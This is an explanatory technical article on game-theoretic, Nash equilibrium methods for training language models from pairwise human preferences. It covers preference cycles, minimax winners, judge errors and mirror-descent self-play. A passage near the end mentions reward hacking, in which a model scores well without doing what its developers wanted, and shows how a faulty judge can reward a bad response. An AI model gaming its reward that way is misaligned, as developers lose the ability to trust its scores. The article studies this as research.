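# Nash Equilibrium Methods for Training Language Models on Human Preferences

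## Preference comparisons as a two-player game

Nash equilibrium methods are a family of algorithms for training language models on human preferences. They use pairwise comparisons, in which a person, or a model standing in for a person, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual approach converts these comparisons into a score for every response and then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. Nash methods skip the score and treat each comparison as a game between two players. Each player submits a response and wins if the annotator picks it. Training aims at the game's Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of responding that no rival beats more than half the time.

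A language model builds a response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so for every prompt x the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y. This distribution is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user panicking about tomorrow's presentation. One reply is brisk, another is sympathetic, and two policies may differ only in how often they produce each. Few people could write a rule for which reply is better, but most can choose when they see both.

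### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to learn from such choices. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues trace it to 2011 in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). That year, two groups independently proposed inferring a learning system's goal from comparisons of its behaviour. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors gave RLHF the form that later work copied, and OpenAI's ChatGPT made it widely known.

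Lambert describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, these steps used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts with comparisons and 31,000 prompts for the final training. Developers now combine RLHF with other training stages, notably reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but still use it for style and subtler preferences.

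To get from choices to scores, the reward model relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has one number r(y), and for a given prompt the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that one response wins:

P(y beats y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

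The final step then looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(y) over responses drawn from π − τ · KL(π, μ)

where μ is the reference policy, normally the instruction-following model from which training began. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that μ rarely produced. The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimisation of a stand-in tends to find its errors. The solution has a simple form: multiply each response's probability under μ by exp(r(y)/τ) and renormalise. As τ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring response.

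Giving each response a single score is convenient, but it makes the strong assumption that people's preferences are transitive: if y beats y' more than half the time and y' beats y'' more than half the time, then y must beat y'' more than half the time too. The Bradley–Terry formula also fixes how often y must win. If y wins 90% of its comparisons with y', and y' wins 90% with y'', the odds multiply and y has to win about 99% with y''. Statisticians have shown that fitting recovers the true scores when the data follow the model, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts, but real preference data may not follow it.

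### A cycle that no score can represent

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and annotators split into equal thirds. One third ranks them, from best to worst, y2, y1, y3, another y1, y3, y2, and the last y3, y2, y1. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds of annotators prefer y2 to y1, two thirds prefer y1 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y2.

| Probability that the row response wins | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 |
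|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| y2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| y3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A score would have to satisfy r(y2) > r(y1) > r(y3) > r(y2), which is impossible. This is the eighteenth-century Condorcet paradox with responses in place of candidates. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no exact ties, some score agrees with every majority preference if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The result holds for any score, whether or not it uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

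A reward model trained on the cycle will still assign scores, but they depend on which pairs the annotators compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives every response the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pair. If they never compared y3 with y2, the best fit ranks y2 highest and predicts that it beats y3 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Leaving out a different pair would have put a different response on top.

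How much this matters depends on how often real comparisons form cycles. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of draws produced a cycle. They also prove that if three or more annotators each draw a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses approaches one exponentially fast as n grows, even when some responses are moderately more popular than others. This doesn't show that cycles are important in practice, because real annotators surely agree more than random rankings do, and a cycle among mediocre responses does little harm if another response beats them all.

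Most direct measurements of intransitivity come from language models acting as judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to questions and found transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of only 2% for GPT-4o on a five-point scale, and a higher rate for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These judges are no longer current, and stronger successors would probably violate transitivity less often. But violations may be more common when a model trains against itself, because the responses being compared are nearly equal in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's choices generally became less transitive as the models under comparison came closer in quality.

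The common practice is to treat a cycle as noise around one true ordering, but this is disputed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single model's repeated choices can mix several consistent orderings, just as a population's choices mix those of different people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) proposes that human cycles can arise when different attributes of the responses decide different comparisons. Replacing the score helps little if cycles are mostly judge error, but if they come from real disagreement, the score discards part of what the annotators expressed.

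### The preference game

The alternative is to use the comparison probabilities directly. The preference function P(y beats y') takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The model that computes it during training is called the judge. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting from a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then refining it on human comparisons. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the learned preference function does not depend on which policy generated the responses, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. With finite data, this advantage is only partial. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes another construction, which replaces the difference of two scores with a function s(y, y') that changes sign when the responses are swapped and can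 represent cyclic preferences.

The preference function must satisfy P(y beats y') + P(y' beats y) = 1, so a response beats itself exactly half the time. Prompted judges do not automatically meet this condition, because the order of the answers affects their judgments. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers, Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4 matched human choices almost two percentage points less often. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders restores the condition.

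Taking expectations extends the function from responses to policies:

P(π beats π') = average of P(y beats y') over prompts x, with y drawn from π(·|x) and y' drawn from π'(·|x)

This is the win rate of π against π'. In the preference game, one player picks π, the other picks π', and each receives its own win rate as payoff. The payoffs add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Some papers subtract one half from every payoff to make the game zero-sum, without changing its equilibria. If a policy can answer each prompt independently of the others, the game splits into a separate game for each prompt, so looking at one prompt is enough to understand how it works.

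A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays fixed. In the preference game, the best win rate that a player can guarantee against every opponent is at most one half, because the opponent can copy the player's policy, and a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. If the player instead chooses after seeing the opponent's policy, it can do the copying, so the win rate it can guarantee is at least one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that these two win rates are equal in a constant-sum game where players may randomise, so both are one half, which is also each player's win rate at equilibrium.

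So some policy π* wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use it, each wins half the time and neither can do better by switching, so the pair (π*, π*) is an equilibrium. The theorem requires that any mixture of two available policies is also available. This is true when a policy can assign any probabilities to the responses, but it may not be true for a neural network of fixed size.

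Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this ideal. It equals one half minus the policy's worst-case win rate, and it is zero at equilibrium and positive otherwise. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the duality gap, which is exactly twice the exploitability when there are no KL penalties. Because the win rate is linear in the opponent's probabilities, there is always a worst-case opponent that plays a single response, so in a small game one can find the worst-case win rate by trying every response.

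In the three-response cycle, let a policy play y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. From the table, its win rates are

- against y1: 1/2 + (p2 − p3)/6
- against y2: 1/2 + (p3 − p1)/6
- against y3: 1/2 + (p1 − p2)/6

All three are at least one half only if p2 ≥ p3 ≥ p1 ≥ p2, so the probabilities must be equal. The uniform mixture is therefore the only equilibrium, and it wins half the time against any policy. A policy that always plays y1 loses to y2 two thirds of the time, so its exploitability is 1/6. Splitting evenly between y1 and y2 lowers exploitability to 1/12, and y2 is still the best reply.

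Exploitability is hard to measure for a real language model because nobody can try every response. The guarantee also depends on the judge. In the test by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. A policy that is unbeatable under a judge that favors longer answers will probably be long-winded.

### One model on both sides

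The standard way to find an equilibrium is to train two players against each other. For language models, this requires holding two large networks in memory, and adversarial training is unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a single player against itself is enough to find an equilibrium.

If two identical copies of a policy play against each other and use the same learning rule, they stay identical throughout training. Because the copies start out identical and P(π beats π') = 1 − P(π' beats π), both would gain the same amount by shifting probability to a given response, so they make the same update in every round. One model can therefore train against its own current policy, which is called self-play. (The proof also covers learning rules that involve chance.) In practice, one samples several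 responses to a prompt from the model, has the judge compare them in pairs, and rewards each response with its share of wins. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies that training produces, and the final policy may behave quite differently.

The argument applies only if the two players are interchangeable, meaning that both can choose from the same policies and the judge's preference does not depend on the order of presentation. It does not cover games in which the players have different roles.

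### Where the idea came from

The equilibrium entered machine learning through web search. A search engine can show a user a blend of two candidate rankings and observe which one the user prefers, but this doesn't measure how good either ranking is. Work on this "dueling bandits" problem usually assumed that one option beats all the others. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) dropped that assumption. It defined the von Neumann winner, a randomised choice that beats or ties every alternative, and used the minimax theorem to show that one always exists. It also compared policies, which choose an option based on context such as the user or the query, instead of comparing single options. Its simplest algorithm ran two copies of a learning rule against each other and needed time and memory proportional to the number of policies. Two other algorithms needed time and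 memory that grew only logarithmically with the number of policies, provided they could call a classification algorithm.

Munos and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, brought the idea to language models in December 2023. They added a KL penalty for each player and tested the resulting algorithms on text summarisation. Swamy and colleagues followed in 2024 with the single-player argument, which they tested on simulated control tasks rather than on text. They took the name minimax winner from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, where the concept dates back to the 1960s and is sometimes called a maximal lottery. By August 2026, Cai and colleagues had listed about a dozen successor methods, which they divide by whether the convergence proof covers the average of the policies seen in training or the last one.

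## What the equilibrium selects, compared with maximising a reward

Reward maximisation and the preference game can produce different policies from the same comparisons. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses and chooses at random, with equal odds, in the other two pairs.

| Type | Share of the population | Always picks |
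|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − e | y2 over y1 |
| 2 | 1/3 + e/2 | y1 over y3 |
| 3 | 1/3 + e/2 | y3 over y2 |

Here e is a small number that makes type 1 slightly rarer than the other types when positive and slightly more common when negative. When a random person compares y2 with y1, type 1 always picks y2 and everyone else picks it half the time, so P(y2 beats y1) = (1/3 − e) + (2/3 + e)/2 = 2/3 − e/2. By the same calculation, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2, each with probability 2/3 + e/4. At e = 0, these probabilities give the three-response cycle from the earlier table.

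A reward model still has to rank the three responses. Munos and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores, given unlimited data, reproduce each response's average win rate against the mix of responses in the training data, so the response with the highest average gets the top score. If the data contain the three responses equally often, and a response counts as beating itself half the time, the averages are 1/2 + e/4 for y1, 1/2 for y3 and 1/2 − e/4 for y2. A tiny change in the population that moves e from just above zero to just below it therefore switches a score-maximising policy from always playing y1 to always playing y2.

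To find the equilibrium, write a for the margin by which y2 beats y1 (its win probability minus one half), b for the margin of y1 over y3, and c for the margin of y3 over y2. A policy that plays the responses with probabilities p1, p2 and p3 has these win rates:

- against y1: 1/2 + a·p2 − b·p3
- against y2: 1/2 + c·p3 − a·p1
- against y3: 1/2 + b·p1 − c·p2

At equilibrium none of them is below one half, so a·p2 − b·p3, c·p3 − a·p1 and b·p1 − c·p2 are all at least zero. Since c times the first, b times the second and a times the third add up to zero, each of the three must be zero. Therefore p1 : p2 : p3 = c : b : a, so each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

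In the example, a = 1/6 − e/2 and b = c = 1/6 + e/4. The margins add up to 1/2, so the equilibrium is (1/3 + e/2, 1/3 + e/2, 1/3 − e). The probabilities change continuously as e passes through zero.

### How far the example goes

Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is more aligned with the diversity of human preferences. The example supports a weaker conclusion than that.

The jump depends on leaving out the KL penalty. For small e, the fitted scores are about e for y1, 0 for y3 and −e for y2. Suppose e = 0.02, τ = 0.1 and the reference policy plays all three equally often. Under the RLHF solution given earlier, the trained policy then plays y1 about 40% of the time, y3 33% and y2 27%. These probabilities also change smoothly with e, and the jump appears only as τ shrinks towards zero.

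The equilibrium also jumps, but in a different place. Suppose the margin a shrinks to zero and then changes sign, so that y1 narrowly beats y2. Just before the change, the equilibrium splits its probability between y1 and y2 in the ratio c to b. Just after it, the equilibrium plays only y1, which now beats both rivals.

The equilibrium also does not represent people in proportion to their numbers. When e = 0.3, type 1 makes up 3.3% of the population and types 2 and 3 make up 48.3% each. The equilibrium plays y1 and y2 48.3% of the time each, and y3 only 3.3% of the time. Yet the only firm preference of type 3 people, almost half the population, is for y3 over y2. Their favourite gets almost no weight because its weight depends on the margin between y1 and y2, which are nearly tied. The equilibrium guarantees that no rival wins more than half the time against it, which does not require giving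 each group its share.

### When one response beats every other

A response that beats each of the others more than half the time is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, the equilibrium consists of a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and that this is then the only equilibrium. Any policy that sometimes plays another response wins less than half the time against the Condorcet winner, because its other responses lose more often than not and its copies of the winner only break even. Conversely, a policy that always plays a response that isn't a Condorcet winner loses to whatever beats that response. A mixture of two responses loses to whichever of the two beats the other, so an equilibrium that isn't a single response must mix at least three.

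If 51% of people prefer one response to each alternative, the unregularised equilibrium gives everyone that response, without the promised diversity. Any remaining variety in a trained model comes from the KL penalty, which reward maximisation also uses.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the top-scoring response is the Condorcet winner, and both the equilibrium and reward maximisation select it. They can disagree when the model fails, even if the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank three responses y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, and three annotators rank them y3, y1, y2. Here y3 beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium selects it. But y1 beats y2 by five votes to none, which raises its average win rate to 70%, compared with 60% for y3, so the reward model ranks y1 first.

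It isn't obvious that y3 is the better answer. All five annotators rank y1 first or second, while two rank y3 last, so a developer who wants to avoid annoying users might well choose y1. On the other hand, y1 wins only because the comparison includes y2, which nobody ranks first. Without y2, the same annotators put y3 on top. An equilibrium doesn't depend on such responses in this way, because an unbeatable policy stays unbeatable when a response it never plays is removed.

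Maximising reward and finding the equilibrium can also give different results when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, if the policy can't set its probabilities freely. Munos and colleagues take three responses, y1, y2 and y3, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and require the policy to play y1 exactly twice as often as y2. The policy can then choose a gamble (two thirds y1, one third y2), the safe response y3, or a mixture of these. Maximising reward selects the gamble, which has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69. The equilibrium selects y3, which beats the gamble 50 times in 99. The gamble's average is raised by y2's high score, but the win rate depends only on how often each side wins. A neural network, or any policy under a strong KL penalty, faces constraints of roughly this kind, though the margin in the example is tiny.

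### Maximal lotteries and the Smith set

The equilibrium's counterpart in voting theory is the maximal lottery, which Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, trace to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). The lottery picks the winner of an election at random, with probabilities set so that no rival candidate would get more than half the votes against it on average. If one candidate beats each of the others one-on-one, the lottery always elects that candidate.

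When there is no Condorcet winner, the Smith set takes its place. This is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A Condorcet winner forms a Smith set of one. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, an equilibrium plays only responses in the Smith set. Suppose a policy also plays some responses from outside the set, and its opponent plays the same mixture with those responses left out. The policy's Smith set responses win half the time on average against this opponent, and its outside responses win less than half the time. The policy therefore wins less than half the time overall, so it is not an equilibrium.

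The equilibrium can give zero probability to some responses in the Smith set. In a four-response example from Liu and colleagues, y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one, while y4 beats y1 and loses to y2 and y3 by the same margin. All four responses are in the Smith set, but the only equilibrium gives a probability of one third each to y1, y2 and y3 and zero to y4.

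### Offering the user several answers

The loss of diversity matters more when a product shows several answers and lets the user choose. Cai and Zheng study a model that draws k independent samples from its policy and lets each user pick a favourite. They construct preferences for which the equilibrium policy's guaranteed win rate against a rival with one answer stays arbitrarily close to one half, however large k is.

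Suppose 51% of users prefer y1 and 49% prefer y2. The equilibrium policy always plays y1, so ten samples are all y1, and 49% of users would still prefer a rival that plays y2. A policy that played each response half the time would give any user a 75% chance of seeing their favourite in two samples, and a 97% chance in five.

Cai and Zheng prove that the best general guarantee for k samples is a win rate of k/(k + 1), and that the equilibrium of a game with k + 1 players achieves it. Each player submits one response, and its payoff is the probability that a user prefers that response to all k others. If all players use the same policy, by symmetry each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no other response does better against the same k opponents, so the k samples have a win rate of at least k/(k + 1) against any rival response. For k = 1, this is the ordinary preference game,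 with its guarantee of one half.

A policy trained for k samples has a weaker guarantee when the user sees fewer than k. If a developer trains for four answers but shows one, the guaranteed win rate is only 1/5, compared with 1/2 for the ordinary equilibrium. Cai and Zheng also report that there is no general proof that self-play converges to the equilibrium when k is above one.

Another aim is preference matching, in which a model gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, the model would produce it 70% of the time, whereas the equilibrium produces it every time. Changing the payoff, for instance to some function of the win probability, doesn't solve this in general. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth, learnable payoff computed from pairwise preferences guarantees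 a unique equilibrium that matches the target proportions, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who wants proportional answers therefore needs another method, or has to rely on the reference policy and the KL penalty.

### Whether real preferences cycle

The equilibrium differs from a single best response only when there is no Condorcet winner, so it matters how often that happens. Liu and colleagues prove that if each annotator draws a ranking at random, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, and with more annotators it falls faster. Like their theorem on cycles, this result allows some responses to be more popular than others, as long as the popularity ratios stay bounded.

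This result is about small panels. It assumes a random-ranking model, the Luce model, in which every response has a popularity weight and a random person ranks y above y' with probability equal to y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. That is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so the population as a whole has no cycle, and if one response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner. The cycles appear because three or five people drawn from that population give noisy majorities. The preference function is defined by what a random person would choose, so a judge that estimates it should average this noise out. The theorem is a reason not to treat a handful of votes per comparison as the truth, but it provides little evidence about whether a large population cycles.

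There is little direct evidence of cycles in people's preferences. Liu and colleagues cite one study of cycles in real-world data, by Kurrild-Klitgaard in 2001. Munos and colleagues say researchers have long studied whether individuals have intransitive preferences, going back to Tversky in 1969, but their own argument uses constructed populations. Neither paper measures how often people's comparisons of language-model answers form cycles, so there is no human rate to compare with the simulation reported earlier.

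The measured rates of 2% to 15% reported earlier show that judges do violate transitivity, but not how many of the violations reflect a stable cyclic preference. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. A judge comparing nearly equal responses is close to tossing a coin. Random choices can be distinguished from a stable preference by asking the judge about the same pairs many times and checking whether the cycle persists in the averages.

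Cycles between whole models are even weaker evidence. Munos and colleagues adapt an old puzzle about dice, in which the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and everyone prefers the larger number. One policy draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. Yet the responses have a perfect ranking, and the equilibrium is to play 9 every time.

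*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes a judge that adds a cyclic term to the usual difference of scores. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, it improved on both a score-only judge and a purely cyclic one, by 1.23% in the version built on the small model Gemma-2B-it. The gain was notable on questions where several answers are equally good, but a score-only judge can also represent ties by giving those answers nearly equal scores. The small overall gain suggests that, on this benchmark at least, a plain score already captures most of what there is to learn. On present evidence, cycles are a reason to expect modest differences between the equilibrium and reward maximisation, concentrated among answers that are close in quality.

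### The judge supplies the payoff

The payoffs in training come from a judge. Shi and colleagues model a faulty judge as a function that distorts the true win probability, and work out which of its mistakes matter. The equilibrium still finds a Condorcet winner if the judge gives every response exactly one half against itself, at least one half to the true winner of every pair, and less than one half to the loser. The sizes of the margins can be badly wrong, and this robustness is useful because judges are often overconfident.

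The mixture inside a cycle is less robust, because its weights depend on the margins. In the example of the three types, a judge that scored every majority as a certain win would make each equilibrium weight exactly one third, whatever e is.

Shi and colleagues prove that, for distortions that are continuous at one half, keeping the solution inside the Smith set also requires the judge's two probabilities for a pair to add up to one. Suppose y1, y2 and y3 beat each other in a cycle by 70% to 30%, and all three beat y4 by 52% to 48%. Suppose also that the judge understates clear wins, reporting 0.52 in place of 0.7, while it reports 0.3 correctly and gives 0.45 in place of 0.48. An even mixture of y1, y2 and y3 then averages 0.44 against itself, while y4 gets 0.45 against that mixture. Always playing y4 becomes a solution for the first player, although y4 loses to each of the others. The loss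 is small here because y4 is only narrowly worse, but the solution is no longer guaranteed to stay inside the Smith set. The game is also no longer symmetric, which undermines self-play with one model. Shi and colleagues note that several judges in practical use, including the one in the original Nash learning paper, don't enforce the condition. The sign-changing judge in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* satisfies it automatically.

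Solving the game is the same as maximising the score r if the payoff is the log-odds of winning and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The payoff for y against y' is then r(y) − r(y'), so the opponent's choice does not affect which response is best.

#### Dependence on the training data

The five-annotator example illustrates the claim by Munos and colleagues that pairwise judges are independent of the training data. Suppose y2 makes up a share q of the responses in the data. Because the fitted scores reproduce average win rates, y1 scores higher than y3 only if 0.5·q − 0.1 is positive, that is, if q is above one fifth. If the language model often produces y2 at the start of training, the reward model will therefore favour y1. Once the language model has learned to avoid y2, a reward model fitted to fresh data would favour y3. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases,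 and a pairwise judge with enough data would put the probability that y3 beats y1 at 60% each time.

This advantage exists only to the extent that the Bradley–Terry model fails, because if that model is right, the fitted scores don't depend on the mix either. The claim therefore depends on the same uncertain evidence about real preferences as the rest of the case for the game. With finite data, a pairwise judge must also learn preferences between pairs, and a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. Where annotators compared nothing similar, both kinds of model have to extrapolate. A reward model does this from its scores, sometimes wrongly, while a pairwise judge's extrapolation depends on how its network generalises.

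Munos and colleagues expect this advantage in general, but their experiments don't isolate it. They warn that their comparison with RLHF mixes differences in algorithm with differences in the quality of the learned models. Part of their reason for the KL penalty is that the judge may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, which would be another form of dependence on the training data. The theoretical point is sound, but it doesn't yet show that a pairwise judge is more reliable than a reward model in practice as the model being trained moves away from its starting point.

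#### Errors at the equilibrium

If the judge's probability is within δ of the true one for every pair, then every win rate is also within δ, and the judge's exact equilibrium has a true exploitability of at most δ. But small errors can change the chosen policy greatly. In an example from Liu and colleagues, y4 beats y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities of 53%, 52% and 51%, while y1 beats y2 with 51%, y2 beats y3 with 51%, and y3 beats y1 with 54%. The equilibrium always plays y4. If the judge errs on one pair and gives y4 a 49.5% chance against y3, there is no longer a Condorcet winner, and by the margin rule the equilibrium plays y3 57% of the time, y4 29% and y2 14%. This policy still wins more than 49% of the time against y4, even though most of the model's answers are now different.

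The bound is weaker when the judge is badly wrong about a few unusual responses, because δ is the largest error over all pairs. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could help avoid reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. But if the judge mistakenly gives one bad response a 51% chance of beating each of the others, that response is a Condorcet winner in the judge's game, and the exact equilibrium plays it every time. Reward maximisation fails in the same way when the reward model overrates one response.

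## Self-play by mirror descent, and why only the average converges

With three responses, a few lines of algebra give the equilibrium. A language model can write far too many responses for that, so training has to approach the equilibrium in steps, using only comparisons a judge can make. The simplest step is to treat the current policy as the opponent and find a nearby policy that beats it.

### One step

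Let wₜ(y) be the win rate of response y against πₜ, the policy in round t. It is the average of P(y beats y') over responses y' drawn from πₜ, which a developer estimates from a few samples. The next policy, πₜ₊₁, is the policy π that maximises

P(π beats πₜ) − KL(π, πₜ)/η

η is the step size, and a larger η weakens the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The objective is the RLHF objective with the win rate in place of the score and the current policy in place of the reference policy. Because the current policy changes during training, the objective does not keep the model near where training started.

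The solution multiplies each response's probability by an exponential and renormalises:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · aₜ(y)) / Zₜ

Here aₜ(y) = wₜ(y) − 1/2 is the response's lead over an even match, and Zₜ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. (Using the win rate instead of the lead gives the same policy, since the extra constant cancels.) To see that this is the maximum, solve the formula for the lead and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

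1/2 + (log Zₜ − KL(π, πₜ₊₁))/η

Since KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, the best choice of π is πₜ₊₁ itself.

This update is mirror descent, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge in computer science. In the three-response cycle, y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2, each two thirds of the time. If the policy plays y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), then y1 wins 48.3% of the time against it, y2 wins 55% and y3 wins 46.7%. One update with a step size of 6 changes the probabilities to about (0.443, 0.397, 0.160). Probability moves to y2 because it is the best reply to a policy that plays too much y1.

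### From regret to the average policy

Regret is the standard measure for learning rules of this kind. It compares what the learner scored over T rounds with what the best single response would have scored against the same opponents. In self-play the learner's opponent is itself, so it wins half the time in every round. Its regret against a fixed response y is therefore the sum of y's leads over the T rounds, where y's lead in a round is its win rate minus one half.

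The average policy picks one of the T policies uniformly at random for each prompt and uses it to generate the whole response. The win rate of y against the average policy is the mean of its win rates against the T policies, so y's lead over it is y's regret divided by T. The average policy's exploitability is the largest such lead. Any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than T therefore drives the exploitability of its average policy to zero.

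Mirror descent is such a rule. Taking logarithms of the update and adding them up over T rounds gives

log(final probability of y) = log π₁(y) + η · (sum of y's leads) − (sum of the log Zₜ)

The left side cannot exceed zero, since no probability exceeds one. A response that kept on beating the policy would see its probability grow exponentially, so its total lead has to stay limited. The last term is small too. Zₜ is the average of exp(η · aₜ(y)) over responses drawn from πₜ, where the leads average zero and span a range of at most one, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) then caps log Zₜ at η²/8. Rearranging gives, with y the best reply to the average policy,

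exploitability of the average policy ≤ log(1/π₁(y))/(η · T) + η/8

If training starts with equal probability on each of N responses, the best step size is √(8 · log N / T), and the bound becomes √(log N / (2T)). Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds.

The guarantee depends on the number of possible responses, N, only through log N, but for language models even log N is large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, log N is about 1,037, and guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 would take roughly 200,000 rounds. Starting from a trained model reduces this number if the guarantee only needs to cover rivals that resemble that model. The same proof works with a rival policy in place of a single response, with log N replaced by the rival's KL divergence from the starting model. For rivals at a divergence of 10, the guarantee of 0.05 takes about 2,000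 rounds.

### What the published theorems assume

Swamy and colleagues, whose method is called SPO, show that the regret argument holds for any learning rule whose regret grows slowly, including ordinary gradient descent. For tasks with several decisions in a row, they run a separate copy of mirror descent at each possible history. They bound the average policy's gap by 8H√(log A / T), where H is the number of decisions and A the number of options at each. This gap is four times the exploitability because they score wins as +1 and losses as −1 and add both players' possible gains.

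In real training, we never observe the win rate of every response, so Swamy and colleagues extend the result to the case where each round reveals a single comparison between two sampled responses. To estimate a sampled response's win rate, the algorithm divides the outcome by the probability of sampling that response, which is correct on average. It also samples uniformly at random a small fraction of the time. The bound still shrinks as 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, but it now depends directly on the number of responses rather than on its logarithm. Swamy and colleagues also allow the policy to stay frozen while a batch of comparisons accumulates, provided the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

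That condition is hard to meet with a large network. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply the same update to language models in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO). They prove that the average policy's duality gap shrinks as 1/√T if the step size shrinks at the same rate and the model can represent each update exactly. The hidden constant depends on the probability the starting model gives its least likely response, and they call it "a (large) constant" in their proof. They split about 60,000 prompts into three portions and ran three training rounds. If each prompt counts as one of the T rounds, each batch holds 20,000 rounds, while √T is about 245.

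They also set the step size η to 1,000. The η/8 term in the bound is then 125, while exploitability can never exceed one half, so the bound is uninformative. Taken literally, this step size would multiply the probability of a response that wins 51% of its comparisons by about 22,000, relative to one that wins half. A short fine-tuning run presumably moves the model much less than that. Still, the theorem explains where the update comes from and does not describe the trained models.

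*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies how close each round gets to the exact mirror descent update. Its method, DNO, also follows mirror descent, but its step size divides the win rate, so it is the inverse of η here. For the convergence of the average policy, the paper refers to Swamy and colleagues, whose result applies if every round reaches the exact update. Its own theorem shows that the average squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact update falls in inverse proportion to the number of training pairs. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of responses.

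The bound also contains a coverage factor, which is large when the training pairs miss the responses on which the learned policy and its target disagree. Rosset and colleagues use this factor to argue for training mainly on the model's own samples. They expect each round's error to simply add to the bound for the average policy, but do not prove this.

### Why the final policy spirals outward

None of these results implies that the last policy is close to the equilibrium. In the cycle, the policy moves away from it. The KL divergence from the equilibrium (a third each) to the policy is 0.070 at the start, when the policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and 0.091 after one update.

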